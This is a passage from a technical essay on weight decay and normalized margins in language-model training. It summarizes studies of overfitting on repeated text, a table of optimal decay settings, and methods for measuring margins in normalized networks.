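The ideal model therefore has a negative margin half the time, so a low percentile of its margins is negative and the margin bounds don't apply. The same was true in the machine-translation experiments with large vocabularies. Doubling all the scores would double the first margin, but it would also make the model overconfident and raise its loss.

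Formulas that predict a language model's loss allow for this uncertainty. The formula in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) includes a constant loss that no amount of data or model size can remove. The theorems that link training to large margins instead assume that the network can classify every training example correctly and drive the loss toward zero.

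### Repeated text brings overfitting back

Computing power is growing faster than the supply of good text, so developers increasingly train on the same text several times. Overfitting then returns, and much stronger weight decay can help. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) limited models to 200 million distinct tokens and tuned the learning rate, the number of passes and the decay together. The best decay was 0.8 for a model with 150 million parameters and 3.2, about 30 times the default, for one with 1.4 billion. The largest model did worse than one less than half its size when both used the default, but larger models were always better with tuned decay.

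*What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) also found that ordinary language models trained on repeated data improved steadily as weight decay rose from 0.1 to 0.5. A decay of 0.1 did not prevent overfitting. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), more repetition again required more weight decay, up to 1.6 for a model with 30 million parameters.

Lovelace and colleagues measured the trade-off. In the simplest version of their formula, repetition adds

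$$P\cdot R\cdot\frac{N}{U}$$

to the loss, where $R$ is the number of passes after the first, $N$ the number of parameters and $U$ the number of distinct tokens. The coefficient $P$ measures how easily a model overfits. Raising decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut $P$ by about 70%, so a model could repeat its data about three times as often for the same penalty. But it also raised the loss in a single pass.

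Strong decay therefore helps only when the data is repeated enough times. For 250 million distinct tokens, the formula predicted that strong decay would overtake weak decay at about $3\times10^{18}$ arithmetic operations of training. At $10^{19}$ operations, the model trained with strong decay reached a perplexity of 20.3, compared with 23.1 for the one trained with weak decay. (Perplexity is $e$ raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.) The two models also differed in size and number of passes, which were set using the formula, so decay alone doesn't account for the difference in perplexity.

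The need for strong decay also depends on the batch size. Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a billion distinct tokens. Tuning the decay mattered with batches of 512 sequences, but with batches of 64, a decay of 0.3 was best for both one pass and 20 passes. The validation loss was also lower with the smaller batches, at 2.98 instead of 3.12. Min suggests that the noisier gradients of small batches already limit overfitting.

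| Study | Parameters | Training text | Best decay for validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | 0.5 to 1 billion | Fresh, 20 tokens per parameter | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| Han and colleagues | 4 billion | Fresh, 20 tokens per parameter | 1.0 |
| Han and colleagues | 1 billion | Fresh, 140 tokens per parameter | 0.1 |
| Kim and colleagues | 150 million | 200 million tokens, 16 passes | 0.8 |
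| Kim and colleagues | 1.4 billion | 200 million tokens, 8 passes | 3.2 |
| Min, batches of 64 | 1.5 billion | 1 billion tokens, 20 passes | 0.3 |

These settings are only roughly comparable, because the effect of weight decay depends on its product with the learning rate. In Kim and colleagues' runs, the best weight decay varied by a factor of 4 across model sizes, but the product varied by only a factor of 2.

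In language modeling, normalized margins are most likely to be useful when models train on repeated text, where there is a generalization gap and weight decay reduces it. But these studies measured losses and test scores, not normalized margins, so they don't show whether the margins play any part.

### Measuring margins in normalized networks

**Folding the normalization into the weights** works for batch normalization after training, when the standard deviation $\sigma$ that it divides by is fixed. We replace a unit's weights $w$ by $\frac{g}{\sigma}w$, where $g$ is the learned factor that multiplies the normalized signal. Doubling $w$ also doubles $\sigma$, so the folded weights don't depend on the original scale of $w$. The path-norm toolkit folds trained ResNets this way, but the norms were too large to give informative bounds. Folding fails for LayerNorm and RMSNorm because their divisors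 change with every input.

**Margins at inner layers** don't use weight norms. The 2018 regressions of Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues used such margins, dividing distances to the decision boundary by the spread of the signals. Scaling the weights before a normalization layer changes the distance and the spread by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. This is the best tested of the three repairs. It predicted the generalization gap well, but the regressions covered only image networks, some of which had not fitted their training data. The result may not carry over to language models.

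**Using only the output layer's norm** is the simplest repair. If RMSNorm comes just before the output layer, the $h$ signals entering that layer always form a vector of length $\sqrt h$, once we fold any learned factors into the output matrix $V$. The only scale left to remove is that of $V$, which gives the normalized margin

$$\frac{\gamma(x,y)}{\sqrt h\,\|V\|_\sigma}.$$

Huang and Li's sine networks are the closest tested case, because a sine limits the signals entering the output layer much as normalization does. But their guarantee relied on whole-number inputs, and in general this measure does not limit how complicated the earlier layers are. A network could memorize random labels with large normalized margins by mapping each training example to a vector that points toward its assigned class.

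The indirect evidence about the output layer is also mixed. Weight decay on that layer had little effect in Zhang and colleagues' image networks. Min, however, trained language models that use one matrix both to embed input tokens and to compute output scores. With batches of 64, applying decay to that matrix lowered the validation loss on repeated text from 2.971 to 2.946. Because the matrix has both roles, the improvement may have come from a change in the input embeddings rather than in the output margins.
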